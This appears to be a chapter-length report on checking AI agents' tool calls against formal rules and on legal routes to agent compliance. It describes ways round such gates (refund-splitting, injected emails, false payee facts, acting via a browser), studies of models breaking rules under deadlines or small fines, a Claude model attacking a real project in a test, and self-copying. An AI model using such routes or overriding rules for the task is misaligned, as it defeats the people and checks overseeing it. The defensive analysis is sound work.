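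## AI agents whose actions pass through a rule-checking gate

An AI agent built on a language model affects anything outside its own conversation only by sending requests to other programs. This makes rules easier to apply to its actions than to those of a driverless car, which has to interpret the road before a traffic rule can be applied. A company can put a gate in front of those programs to check each request against formal rules and run it only if the rules allow it.

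### How an agent acts

A language model only produces text. Desai and Riedl (2025) explain in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* how that text turns into action. The developer gives the model hidden instructions that list the available tools, such as a weather service or a payment system, and the format for requesting each one. In a tool call, the model writes a request in that format, and the surrounding software intercepts the text, runs the tool and passes back the result. Looking up the weather changes nothing, but other calls can move money, delete files or order goods.

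The gate sits between the model's text and the tool. If a shop's agent writes a request to refund €620 to a customer called Ana, the gate reads the name of the tool, the customer and the amount, then runs the call, refuses it or refers it to a human. It doesn't need the model's reason for the request. The calls also form a ready-made trace with exact names and amounts, so nobody has to judge what happened, as they would when deciding whether a vehicle's wheel had crossed a line.

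### AgentSpec, a research language

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for such rules. In their example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son. The agent might instead pay a new employee called Bob, so the user adds a rule:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

Before any transfer, the software checks whether the recipient is a family member. If not, it asks the user to confirm. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a preset action or make the language model reconsider its plan.

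Wang, Poskitt and Sun define mathematically what happens when a rule applies, but prove no theorems about it. Each check is an ordinary Python function written by a developer or a language model, and nothing guarantees that one named `is_to_family_member` recognises family members. Because these functions can contain any code, Rice's theorem implies that no tool can work out in general what a set of rules will allow. AgentSpec also allows any action that no rule catches, so a forgotten rule leaves a gap.

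*Sapien* (2026) presents a newer language for writing policies that describe whole sequences of calls. A policy permits a call only if the agent's calls so far, followed by the new one, could be the start of an allowed sequence. It can also carry values from one call to the next, for example to require that a refund go to the customer whose identity the agent verified.

### Cedar, a deployed language

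Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division, developed Cedar, an open-source language for writing rules about who may do what in an application. In March 2026, AWS made a Cedar-based gate for agents' tool calls generally available (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). A Cedar rule starts with "permit" or "forbid", names who is acting, the action and the thing acted on, and can add conditions with "when" and "unless" (*AutoCedar*, 2026).

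Cedar denies requests by default and allows one only if at least one permit rule matches and no forbid rule does. Wiles chose the same default for Fluffy's taser. *Brain API* (2026) points out that software with the opposite default would admit whatever the forbid rules failed to catch, silently inverting what the rules' author meant.

*How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes how Cedar's developers wrote a model of its decision engine in Lean and proved properties of the model. They also proved that the validator, which checks policies before anyone uses them, is sound, meaning that a policy that passes will not later cause certain errors, such as testing whether a name is less than 500. Building the model and the proofs exposed four bugs, which the developers fixed. *Cedar* (2024) describes a translation of policies into logic that lets a solver show, for instance, that a tidied-up policy permits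 exactly the same requests as the old one.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Does a forbid rule always override a permit rule? | Proved for the Lean model |
| Does the validator rule out the errors it should? | Proved for the Lean model |
| Does the program that customers run match the model? | Tests only, no proof |
| Do two given policies permit the same requests? | A solver can prove it |
| Does a policy express what the company wants? | No proof |
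| Are the facts in a request true? | No proof; Cedar takes them as given |

### A refund agent

Suppose a shop has two rules for its refund agent. It must verify a customer's identity before paying a refund, and it must get a human's approval for any refund above €500. If c is the customer and a the amount, the rules in temporal logic are:

G(refund(c, a) → ONCE verified(c))

G((refund(c, a) ∧ a > 500) → ONCE approved(c, a))

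Here "refund" means a refund that the shop actually pays, so an attempt that the gate refuses breaks neither rule. Ana wants €620 back for a washing machine, and the agent makes four calls:

| Call | On record beforehand | Gate's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Refund Ana €620 | Nothing | Refuse: no verified identity, no approval |
| 2. Verify Ana's identity | Nothing | Allow; the check succeeds |
| 3. Refund Ana €620 | Identity verified | Refuse: no approval. A manager then approves €620 |
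| 4. Refund Ana €620 | Identity verified, €620 approved | Allow |

In slightly simplified Cedar, the policy is:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"verify", resource);

permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.identity_verified };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.amount > 500 }
unless { context.human_approved };
```

The sample policy in Classmethod's *[Update] Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore #AWSreInvent* similarly lets users with the role of refund agent pay refunds of less than 200.

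Neither policy stores anything between calls. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) notes that Cedar is stateless by design, which limits rules about the order of actions. The shop's own software, which Cedar's proofs do not cover, therefore has to record that call 2 succeeded and set `identity_verified` to true for later calls. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), Amazon has recently added support for temporal policies through a tool called Dogwood, though how it uses them remains unclear.

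Suppose the shop owes €600 to Ben, whose identity the agent has verified, and the agent pays two refunds of €300. Neither exceeds €500, so the gate allows both and no human sees either. Like the lorry driver's two-minute stops, the two refunds satisfy the rule but defeat its purpose. An agent could do this without bad intent, by trying smaller amounts after the gate refused €600.

The repair is to limit the total. Let T be everything the shop has refunded to the customer in the past 30 days, including the refund now requested:

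G((refund(c, a) ∧ T > 500) → ONCE[≤30 days] approved(c, T))

Ben's first refund brings T to €300 and passes. The second brings T to €600, so the gate refuses it until a human approves that total. The new rule also stops the agent from reusing an approval. Under the old rule, Ana's approval stayed on record, so the agent could have repeated call 4 any number of times and paid €620 each time. Now a second payment would bring T to €1,240, which nobody has approved.

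Plain temporal logic cannot calculate T, just as it could not total a lorry driver's hours. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, recommends a richer logic or a language with numeric computation for such rules. Counters are a simpler option. The gate in *aiAuthZ* (2026) uses them to limit how often an agent can use each tool within fixed periods. If a shop counted euros this way by calendar month, the agent could still pay Ben €300 on 31 January and €300 on 1 February, because the count would restart in February.

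### Breaches stopped and legitimate work blocked

Wang, Poskitt and Sun tested AgentSpec on agents that write code, control a household robot or drive a car. Without rules, the robot carried out many dangerous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop. With handwritten rules it carried out none, while its success rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.62% to 54.26%.

The researchers gave the agent 750 risky instructions, and it tried to run code 422 times. The rules flagged 333 of these attempts, or 79%. They flagged nothing in two categories where, according to the researchers, the agent's code did not contain the intended fault. Excluding those categories, the rules flagged 91% of attempts, consistent with the paper's claim of over 90%. A flag only paused the agent until a human decided whether to let the code run. The researchers made these decisions themselves and let 58 of the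 333 flagged attempts through as harmless.

A more independent test comes from Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. They ran an existing monitor over recordings that other researchers had made. In the largest collection, AgentDojo, attackers plant text in emails or web pages to hijack an agent. Five general rules required an earlier approval for risky types of action, such as payments and deletions. Kekatos and colleagues also tried a narrower rule that flags a payment only if the payee does not appear in the customer's earlier account data. For runs of the model GPT-4o, they found:

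| Rules and tasks | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Five general rules, all tasks | 70.1% | 29.3% |
| Five general rules, banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Five general rules, travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| Payment rule alone, banking | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Unknown-payee rule alone, banking | 70.0% | 24.0% |

A gate that interrupts four out of five legitimate tasks would be unusable for a bank, but this rate is largely due to the recordings, none of which contains an approval. The user gives one instruction at the start and says nothing more, so the general rules could only flag every action of a risky type. In another collection, τ-bench, the agent is instructed to ask before changing anything, and 52.5% of the recordings contain the user's permission before the change. The figures also show only when a rule would have fired. In a live system, the agent might have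 tried another route after a refusal.

Kekatos and colleagues found a semantic error in their own set-up that had produced no warning. To recognise approvals, the program searched tool names for words such as "ack", short for "acknowledge", which also matched "Slack", a messaging service. Correcting this and a similar mistake raised the detection rate from 61.6% to 70.1%.

Rule checks add negligible delay. AgentSpec's checks took 1 to 3 milliseconds, while the agents took 10 to 25 seconds per task. *Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) reports that AWS's own tests of Cedar averaged 7 microseconds per case. Waiting for a human's approval takes far longer than any of these checks.

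Models write less reliable rules than people do. OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, wrote AgentSpec rules that caught 87% of the risky code and prevented five of eight traffic violations, whereas the handwritten rules prevented all eight. Some of o1's rules were too narrow. One protected only the sensitive files named in the examples, and another applied a speed limit for fog and rain only in the fast lane. Others were too broad, such as a ban on all pouring that would have stopped the robot from watering a plant. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but the risk matters because AWS also lets customers write policies in English and converts them to Cedar automatically, and Cedar's validator would accept a policy in which €500 had become €5,000.

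### Company policy and law

The €500 limit is company policy, so a shop that pays €600 without a manager's approval breaks no law. The gate could even cause a breach of the law. In the European Union, a consumer who withdraws from an online purchase in time is generally entitled to a refund within 14 days. If the manager who approves large refunds is on holiday for three weeks, the agent can follow every company rule while the shop misses the legal deadline. A gate that can only block calls cannot prevent this, for the same reason that it could not get Alice's address deleted.

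Researchers have encoded some real legal duties for agents. Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, wrote rules for four GDPR principles and tested them on four agents, one of which is a shop assistant that issues refunds. The rules require that:

- the customer has consented before the agent uses data for marketing
- the agent uses data only for purposes the shop has declared
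- each call contains only data needed for its purpose
- the agent doesn't disclose a customer's data after the customer has asked for erasure

Hublet and colleagues called data minimisation inherently unmonitorable. Kahani and colleagues work around this by having the shop supply a list of necessary data, which specifies an email address and an order number for customer support. The monitor then enforces the list. If the list includes more than is necessary, the shop can collect too much data without the log showing a violation. The erasure rule also covers only part of the legal duty, since it checks what the agent discloses, not whether the shop has deleted the data.

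Kahani and colleagues ran 400 attack dialogues against each agent. They set the agents never to refuse a request, so only the monitor could stop a breach. When the monitor had perfect labels for the personal data in each message, it stopped every breach and blocked no harmless dialogue. When the labelling missed 10% of the data categories, up to 12% of breaches got through, depending on the agent and the rule. Wrongly added labels at the same rate caused false alarms in up to 16% of harmless dialogues. The perfect score with perfect labels mainly confirms that the software applies the rules as written, and they say it does not guarantee the same result in real use.

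Rashie proposes a gate for financial agents based on two American rules. SEC Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers to have controls that stop orders above preset credit or capital limits. This requirement suits a gate well because the limits are numbers. But the broker chooses the numbers, and the rule also requires the controls to be "reasonably designed", which Rashie's formulas do not test. FINRA Rule 3110 requires firms to maintain a system for supervising their staff, and no proof about a single trade can show that a firm has one. Rashie's claim that the design directly satisfies these rules is therefore too strong. One sample policy also forbids trades above 10% of the day's available capital without specifying whether the limit applies to each trade or to their total, the same gap that let Ben's two refunds through.

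*SARC* (2026) describes how an article of the EU's AI Act becomes a check that software can run. Someone derives an obligation from the article, turns it into a constraint and then writes the constraint as code. Legal scholars dispute the first step, but *SARC* takes the obligation as given. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026), which presents another gate, sensibly does not treat research on automated compliance as evidence that such software can determine whether an action is legal. It remains an open question whether even well-known duties, such as purpose limitation, can be expressed and enforced when agents use company data. The ODI's *Machine-readable governance* announced a project in September 2026 to find out.

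### When a model decides what is misleading

Suppose the shop forbids its agent to send customers misleading messages:

G(send(m) → ¬misleading(m))

No program can look up whether a message m is misleading, so the shop might ask a second language model. Several systems do this. *Sapien* allows conditions in plain English and passes them to a model. *Evaluating Bounded Autonomy in Regulated Agentic AI* (2026) turns 16 principles of the UK's financial regulator, such as fair treatment of customers, into prompts that a model uses to criticise an agent's work. Since June 2026, AWS customers have been able to add checks for attacks and sensitive data to the same policies that control tool calls, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026).

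The formula then guarantees only that the agent sends no message that the second model labels as misleading. If the agent writes 1,000 misleading messages and the second model misses 5% of them, about 50 reach customers and are logged as compliant. The messages could also manipulate the second model. Kahani and colleagues compared their test's verdicts on 251 breaches with those of a model given the text of the GDPR. The verdicts matched in 99% of data minimisation cases but only 71% of consent cases, partly because it was unclear when the shop needed consent.

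Using a model this way is still better than leaving the condition out, and a human can review messages the model labels with low confidence. But the shop should not describe the result as formally verified. A court decides whether a message misled a customer, and it would not have to accept the model's label.

### Actions that carry a proof

Some researchers want the agent to prove that each action complies. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, adapt George Necula's 1990s proposal that a program should come with a proof of its own safety. In their system, two parties sign a contract in a formal language, and the agent attaches a Lean proof to every tool call. A gate called the Airlock works out what the agent has to prove, checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct. The untrusted agent has to find the proof, which can be hard, while the gate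 only has to check it, which is easy.

In the paper's example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent. The contract limits spending to €2,000, allows the agent to send the family's passport only to the consulate, and requires every hotel to have a rating of at least 7 out of 10. In an invented session, the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The booking fails because the hotel has no recorded rating, so no valid proof exists. When the agent asks for a rating, the hotel gets only 5. A planted email later tells the agent to send the passport to another address, which fails because the agent cannot prove that the contract allows it. The Airlock blocks both actions without detecting the commission or the trick.

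This approach can enforce limits on totals. If the shop's contract capped Ben's total refunds at €500 without approval, the agent would have to prove before the second payment that 300 + 300 ≤ 500, which it could not do. But if the contract limited only single refunds, the agent could prove that both were allowed. Ciliberto and colleagues accept that enforcement cannot fix an agreement with the wrong terms.

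The contract's conditions provably hold at every moment, whatever the agent does, as long as the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the agent's isolation work as intended and the descriptions of what each tool does are accurate. If a payment tool charges a fee that its description omits, a correct proof can still lead to overspending. The hotel ratings come from a model and prompt that both parties fix at signing, and the contract treats the model's verdict as true. The Airlock records each verdict so that the agent cannot keep asking until it gets a better one, but the family still has no proof that the hotel is good.

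Other proposals use the word "proof" more loosely. In *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026), an action carries a certificate with evidence, such as approvals, that an auditor can replay later. *Computational Jurisprudence* (2026) proposes three levels of evidence. Only the strongest uses zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. A certificate can show who approved a refund, but not that every possible outcome of the call complies with the rules.

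### Software limits in place of penalties

Under agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, a human agent who exceeds their authority may have to pay damages or give up their earnings. Desai and Riedl argue that such penalties cannot discipline software because software does not fear them. They propose using agency law as a list of problems to solve, and they think ordinary software architecture already solves several of these problems in ways "arguably stronger" than the law does.

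Their main example is Marla, a historian who asks an agent to buy books on an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. The agent finds a copy for $24 million, a price that pricing algorithms produced on Amazon in 2011 for a book about flies. It sends the order, but Marla's bank declines the payment because it exceeds her credit limit. A human agent could have signed a contract and left a court to decide whether Marla was bound by it. Here the purchase never happens, because both the seller's and the bank's systems have to accept it. Those systems also check who the buyer is and whether they can pay, whereas a seller dealing with a human agent often has to take the agent's word.

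The argument is convincing for limits that a computer can check, but the bank enforces its own limit, not Marla's. If the book cost $9,000 and her credit limit was $10,000, the payment would go through. She could dispute it afterwards, but that is the kind of slower remedy the architecture was supposed to improve on. These systems also don't check loyalty. An agent that recommends a product because the product's maker pays a commission sends only valid requests. Desai and Riedl recognise this gap and want developers to train models to respect the duties of loyalty that human agents owe. Training can make disloyalty rarer, but it cannot rule it out the way the bank rules out payments over the credit limit.

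Technical controls sometimes need legal backing too. Desai and Riedl mention a March 2026 court order requiring Perplexity, an AI search company, to stop its agent from shopping on Amazon while concealing that it was an agent. They cite the case to show that sellers want to know when they are dealing with software. It also suggests that Amazon's own systems had not been enough to keep the agent out. Proposals to register agents or give them a legal identity address the different problem of finding someone to hold responsible.

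### Ways around the gate and false facts

A gate governs only the actions that pass through it. According to *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, AWS's service checks traffic through its own gateways. If the refund agent can also open a browser where an employee is logged in to the payment provider, it can pay Ben there without the gate recording it. *Mandato* (2026) warns that an agent can bypass its limits when the same code decides on an action and carries it out. AgentSpec has this weakness to some extent because it runs inside the agent's own software. The gate in *aiAuthZ* runs on a separate machine and keeps the passwords there, so the agent can neither change the rules nor bypass the gate to use the tools.

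A call that passes through the gate can lead to others that the gate does not check. Desai and Riedl describe OpenClaw, an agent that can write and run any program on its user's computer. The gate would check "run this program" as one call, though the program may pay a hundred refunds. Rice's theorem rules out a general method for predicting what such programs will do, so the shop would have to run them where they cannot reach the payment system.

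The gate also depends on the facts it receives. Kekatos and colleagues tested this by adding one line to the recordings to make the attacker look like a known payee or contact. The line removed the flag from 94% of the suspicious payments and 99% of the suspicious emails. They then changed the rule to accept a name only if it came from the results of a lookup the agent had made. The trick stopped working, and the rule still caught as many attacks as before. An attacker who controls the system that returns the lookup results could still get through.

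The refund agent needs the same protection. Ana's verified status should come from the identity system, never from her own messages. Kahani and colleagues treat consent this way, so a customer who writes that they agreed to marketing yesterday creates no record of consent. But even a genuine approval record doesn't show that anyone considered the refund. If a manager approves 200 refunds a day without reading them, the gate will still enforce the €500 rule perfectly.

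## Proposals for making AI agents comply

A gate restrains an AI agent only if somebody installs it and keeps it running, and no formal rule can make anyone do that. Wiles concedes this about computational law in general. To address this, researchers have proposed cutting off what a machine needs to run, refusing to deal with unregistered agents, training agents to obey the law, and holding people or companies liable.

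### Power, computing budgets and ratings

Wiles treats enforcement as control over energy and information. A prison restricts a person's access to both. For a machine, energy means electricity and computing time, while information means data, networks and the devices through which it acts. A court could punish a machine by degrees, for instance by limiting its electricity. The harshest penalty would be turning it off, which could be reversed if the verdict proved wrong. Wiles also proposes softer incentives, such as ratings that affect future business (as in Fluffy's contract) and charging an agent's electricity to the people it works for. For these measures to work, the machine need not care about people, as long as they control the resources it needs.

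Wiles acknowledges that this assumes people keep control of the power supply. That is realistic for an agent in a data centre, where the operator can close its account in minutes, but less so for a model that anyone can download, because shutting down one copy leaves the others running. Whoever controls the power must also be willing to cut it. The Australian government could have shut down Robodebt on any day of the four years it ran. And if an agent schedules a hospital's operations, a court that cuts its power also harms the patients.

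Somebody also has to notice the breach. Suppose a breach saves an amount g, the penalty is F and the chance of getting caught is p. An agent that cares only about money complies if

p × F > g

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) based an experiment on this calculation in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* Twelve language models each acted as a company's purchasing assistant and chose a supplier of toner cartridges. A regulation required environmentally certified suppliers for purchases above $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so a breach saved $2,400. A $2,400 fine could not outweigh that saving even if the company was certain to be caught. A $7,200 fine would outweigh it if the chance of being caught was more than one in three.

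When the instructions stated the regulation as a command and did not mention a fine, ten of the twelve models always chose a certified supplier. The researchers then added that the fine was $2,400 and an audit unlikely. These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Compliance with no fine mentioned | Compliance with a small fine and unlikely audit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% |
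| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% |

Gemini 3 Flash returned to 100% compliance when the fine was large and an audit likely. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of day-care centres, in which parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, because they treated it as a price. In their figures, five of the twelve models stayed at 100% with the small fine, although they write that information about penalties substantially reduced compliance in all the models. The experiment also can't show that the fine itself reduced compliance, since the same message revealed that the authorities rarely checked.

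The company would pay this fine, not the model, so the results suggest that some models weigh costs on their owner's behalf. They are not evidence that a model minds being punished. Turning off one of today's language models stops it from acting but probably teaches it nothing. It restarts with the same weights and will behave the same way unless a developer retrains it or the punishment enters its memory. Wiles's remedy would deter only a machine that cared about its electricity, which a future machine might. But the more a penalty matters to a machine, the more reason it has to hide its breaches and find a power supply that people do not control.

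### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a more detailed system, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), in *Law at the Speed of AI*. They argue that existing technical standards can show that an agent has permission to use a computer system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent. Some banks have already begun to block outside agents from customers' accounts because there is no agreed standard for verifying an agent, establishing what the customer authorised or determining who is liable if something goes wrong.

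AULA would give each agent an entry in a public register, a mandate that software can check and a gate called the legal interlock. For the purchasing assistant, it could work as follows:

1. The company registers the agent. The entry ties the agent's software, through a cryptographic code, to a legal person who answers for it, although the public part of the record leaves out the name. The register does not accept an agent whose ownership is unclear.
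2. The company signs a mandate, which states the agent's authority both in ordinary language and in programmable clauses. One clause forbids purchases above $1,000 from uncertified suppliers. Another limits each order to $5,000 unless a manager approves it.
3. The agent tries to order from the supplier that charges $2,800. The interlock checks the order before it goes out and refuses it.
4. The agent tries the certified supplier that charges $5,200. The interlock refers this order to a named manager. If the manager approves, it carries out that exact order and no other.
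5. The supplier's own interlock checks the agent's authority against the register, and both interlocks record what they decided.

The language model no longer decides whether the company follows the rule, so a low chance of an audit would make no difference to this agent. The agent may copy itself only if its mandate allows it, and each copy needs its own entry under the original's. If the company revokes the original's authority, the copies lose theirs too.

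A mandate can also include a clause that applies current legislation. Somebody then has to translate the legislation into code or let a language model interpret it, and both methods produce the errors that earlier sections describe. Blycha and colleagues accept that the results cannot be better than the drafting, and that managers may still approve orders without reading them.

An unregistered agent would be stopped only if others refused to deal with it. Blycha and colleagues want companies to admit only registered agents, and governments to extend their digital identity schemes to agents, which no government has yet done. If most suppliers checked the register, an unregistered purchasing agent would be of little use. But a supplier that does not check can still sell to it, and might win business that way. An agent that logs in with its owner's password may also look like a human customer,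 and an agent that breaks into a computer does not need the victim to accept its credentials. Blycha and colleagues cite research that Anthropic published in October 2026, which suggests that AI models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. They acknowledge that AULA would affect a copy on hardware outside the system only when the copy tried to deal with someone who checks.

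A version of AULA is running in simulations at a supercomputing facility, but no results have appeared, and Blycha and colleagues report no commercial use of the whole system. They say AULA would prevent several kinds of failure "by construction", but they call these design claims that still need an exact specification and an account of how an attacker might defeat the system. The protocol that agents would use to show their authority to other organisations also lacks a full specification. Blycha and colleagues invite governments and companies to confidential commercial discussions, so their view that economies will need something like AULA deserves some caution. The register is still a sensible idea, because a victim cannot sue an agent's owner without knowing who the owner is.

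### Agents that refuse to break the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the restraint into the agent itself. Developers would design agents to serve their users loyally but refuse to break the law for them. The paper contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which are just as loyal but treat the law only as a risk to the person they serve. A henchman avoids crimes that the police would easily trace and commits those they would probably miss. In terms of the formula, it complies only while p × F exceeds g, whereas a law-following agent would refuse even if p were zero.

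This approach does not require programmers to translate a fixed set of rules into code, as many earlier writers assumed they would have to. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that language models can already read statutes and reason about them with some reliability, and they expect future agents to consult lawyers in hard cases. Such an agent could apply words like "reasonable", which a formal gate cannot do without help. However, nobody can inspect the agent's reading of the law as they can inspect a Cedar policy.

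A law-following agent might also avoid exploiting some loopholes in formal rules. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) distinguishes theories that people obey the law because they fear sanctions from theories that they obey because they accept the law as binding. An agent that accepted the law as binding might respect its spirit as well as its letter, unlike the refund agent that paid Ben €600 in two halves, which respected only the letter of the shop's policy.

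O'Keefe and colleagues propose imposing legal duties directly on AI agents, without giving them any rights. One argument for this comes from agency law, which developed on the assumption that agents have their own duty to obey the law, as *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains in its analysis of the proposal. A human accountant can refuse to forge an invoice and may go to prison for agreeing to do it. If software does the accounts, an employer who wants a forged invoice no longer has to find a person willing to take that risk.

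A second argument is that law is a more legitimate source of values for AI than ethics. Developers already have to decide which values to build into their models. Elected legislatures pass laws, and courts can settle disputes about what those laws mean, but ethics has no comparable procedure.

The case for law-following agents is strongest in government, where officials often have immunity from lawsuits. A minister who wants to do something unlawful usually needs many people to help, and some may refuse. A government staffed by AI agents that obey unlawful orders would lose that protection. A law-following agent told to send out Robodebt's bills would have had to refuse if it interpreted the social security legislation as the government's own lawyers did in 2014. The government could then have used ordinary software instead, which doesn't interpret statutes. To prevent that, the law would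 have to require law-following agents for such decisions, not merely allow them.

The law is often unclear, so "refuse to break the law" is a difficult instruction to follow. O'Keefe and colleagues give priority to central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law, and accept that an agent might sometimes take an action it thinks may be illegal. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 requests, each with a 5% chance of being unlawful. Refusing them all would turn away about 950 lawful requests, while accepting them all would break the law about 50 times. Somebody has to decide how much risk the agent may take. A developer that pays damages for unlawful acts but not for needless refusals has a reason to make the agent too cautious, while a developer competing for customers may make it too permissive.

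It may also be unclear whose law applies. An American court might order a company to keep records that European data protection law requires it to erase, and an agent that handles the records cannot obey both. Waymo could rank two of its cars' duties because it wrote the software for both, but neither legislature has to accept a developer's ranking of its laws. In a dictatorship, a law-following agent might help enforce censorship. O'Keefe and colleagues make the argument from legitimacy specifically for democratic societies, so it does not cover this case. A later report by 32 scholars, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, calls the technology only "plausibly desirable".

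### What models profess and what they do

Anyone who wants to rely on law-following agents needs to know whether existing models follow the law. The cheapest way to find out is to ask them. Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) used surveys to study why people comply, and considered four factors: fear of punishment, morality, the disapproval of peers and a sense of obligation to obey. In August 2026, Pratik Sachdeva and Noam Kolt released *Why AIs (Might) Obey the Law*, which adapts Tyler's survey to nine AI models. Legal Theory Blog's *Download of the Week* (2026) reproduces the abstract, which describes three studies:

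- When the models answered as if they were human respondents, their attitudes resembled those of the average person in Tyler's studies. The exception was the sense of obligation, which differed sharply between models.
- When the researchers gave the models a background, such as a race or gender, the answers changed substantially and sometimes followed stereotypes.
- When the models answered as AI systems carrying out realistic tasks, all of them reported near-complete compliance. Some expressed a strong obligation to obey the law, while others were more neutral.

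If every model's self-reported compliance is near perfect, a company can't use the survey to choose between them. The answers also may not reflect a stable attitude, since the second study shows that a few words about race or gender can change them. Differences in the sense of obligation may still matter, but only if they predict what the models do, and the abstract does not report a test of that.

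Knowing the law does not ensure compliance either. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that current evaluations focus mainly on how well models perform legal tasks, but a model that passes a law exam may still break the law when it carries out other tasks.

Tests of agents' behavior are much less reassuring than the survey. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) gave agents harmless-looking requests and checked their tool calls against EU law. Giving them the text of the relevant regulation helped but did not guarantee compliance. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) found that agents tended to prioritize succeeding at the task over complying with American copyright law.

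*Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to* used a test environment called LARA to examine whether a conscientious company could make its agents comply by giving them better instructions. The instructions specified the jurisdiction and included the text of the law, with worked examples of the breaches to avoid. Average compliance rose from 31% to 44%, and the best model reached 70%. LARA's scenarios push agents towards a breach, so these figures do not show how often agents break the law in ordinary work.

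In Okamoto and colleagues' experiment, ignorance of the rule explains few of the breaches. The models chose an uncertified supplier in 6,743 of the trials that the researchers classified, and they mentioned the regulation in 96% of these. Urgency was the most effective at making them ignore it. When the instructions described the regulation neutrally, with a small fine, and the employee mentioned a deadline, no model chose a certified supplier more than 9% of the time. When the researchers added an instruction to follow all applicable laws regardless of what the user asked, only Qwen 3.5 Flash returned to choosing a certified supplier 100% of the time.

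Overall compliance before any such pressure ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%, depending on the model, but these figures probably understate how compliant the models were. In a third of the conditions behind them, the instructions stated that certification was not mandatory, yet the researchers still counted choosing an uncertified supplier as non-compliance. Most of the twelve are also models that anyone can download, and none is among the strongest available in late 2026. More encouragingly, when an employee simply asked a model to double-check a non-compliant choice, it often switched to a certified supplier. Companies could add such a check at little cost, although a few of the models, such as GLM 4.7 Flash, tended to keep their non-compliant choices.

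More capable models can also act against their own judgment. Two reports from October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, describe a security test in which a Claude model attacked a real software project. When the institute later replayed the scenario, the model still carried out attacks, even though it often called such an attack harmful when asked separately. Regulators should therefore rely on records of what agents do and treat agents' opinions about the law as weak evidence at best.

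### Liability for developers, deployers and users

A court can collect a fine from the people and companies behind a language model, though not from the model itself, which owns nothing. Even if the threat of a fine has no effect on the agent, a company that is liable for its agent's unlawful purchases has a reason to install a gate that blocks them and to avoid models that break rules under deadline pressure.

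O'Keefe and colleagues consider duties for anyone who develops, possesses, deploys or uses an agent, where deploying means making the agent available to others. For example, a developer might have to take reasonable care that its agents follow the law, while a deployer might be strictly liable, meaning liable without any proof of carelessness. Each of the three main candidates controls something different:

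| Who is liable | What they control | Why liability may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The training, which affects every copy | Cannot foresee every use, and the victim may be unable to prove that the training caused the harm |
| Deployer | The agent's instructions, tools, gate and logs | May have too little money to pay, or immunity if it is a government |
| User | The task and the reason for it | May be unable to inspect the agent or predict what it will do |

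Choosing only one of them would be a mistake, as the refund agent shows. If the shop installs no gate and the agent pays a fraudster, the shop could have prevented the loss most easily. If the agent ignores clear instructions in thousands of shops, the developer is best placed to correct it. If a customer tricks the agent into paying a false claim, the customer should repay the money.

Courts have begun to apply existing law to such cases, several of which Blycha and colleagues cite. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In *Mobley v Workday* (2024), an American court allowed a claim to proceed that a company selling AI software for screening job applicants had acted as the employers' agent. An injured person may therefore sometimes be able to sue the supplier as well as the company that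 used the software. Under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, courts consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale when they judge whether it is defective.

The limits of legal responsibility for AI systems are still unsettled. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The court has not yet decided whether the safeguards were adequate. In its stock market listing documents, Anthropic warns investors that it is unclear when an agent's actions create binding obligations for the user or company behind it. Anthropic also says it may face claims for harm caused by its agents even if a customer "configured, deployed, or supervised the agent".

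Liability deters a company only up to what the company can pay. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of causing €50 million in damage, and a €100,000 gate would remove the risk. The expected damage is €500,000, so the gate is well worth its cost. But a company with only €1 million can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is €10,000 and it saves money by leaving out the gate. Compulsory insurance could correct this, because an insurer that has to cover the full damage would charge more for an agent without a gate. Insurers would first need to know roughly how often agents cause harm. They may also want to know who answers for each agent, which they could look up in a register like AULA's.

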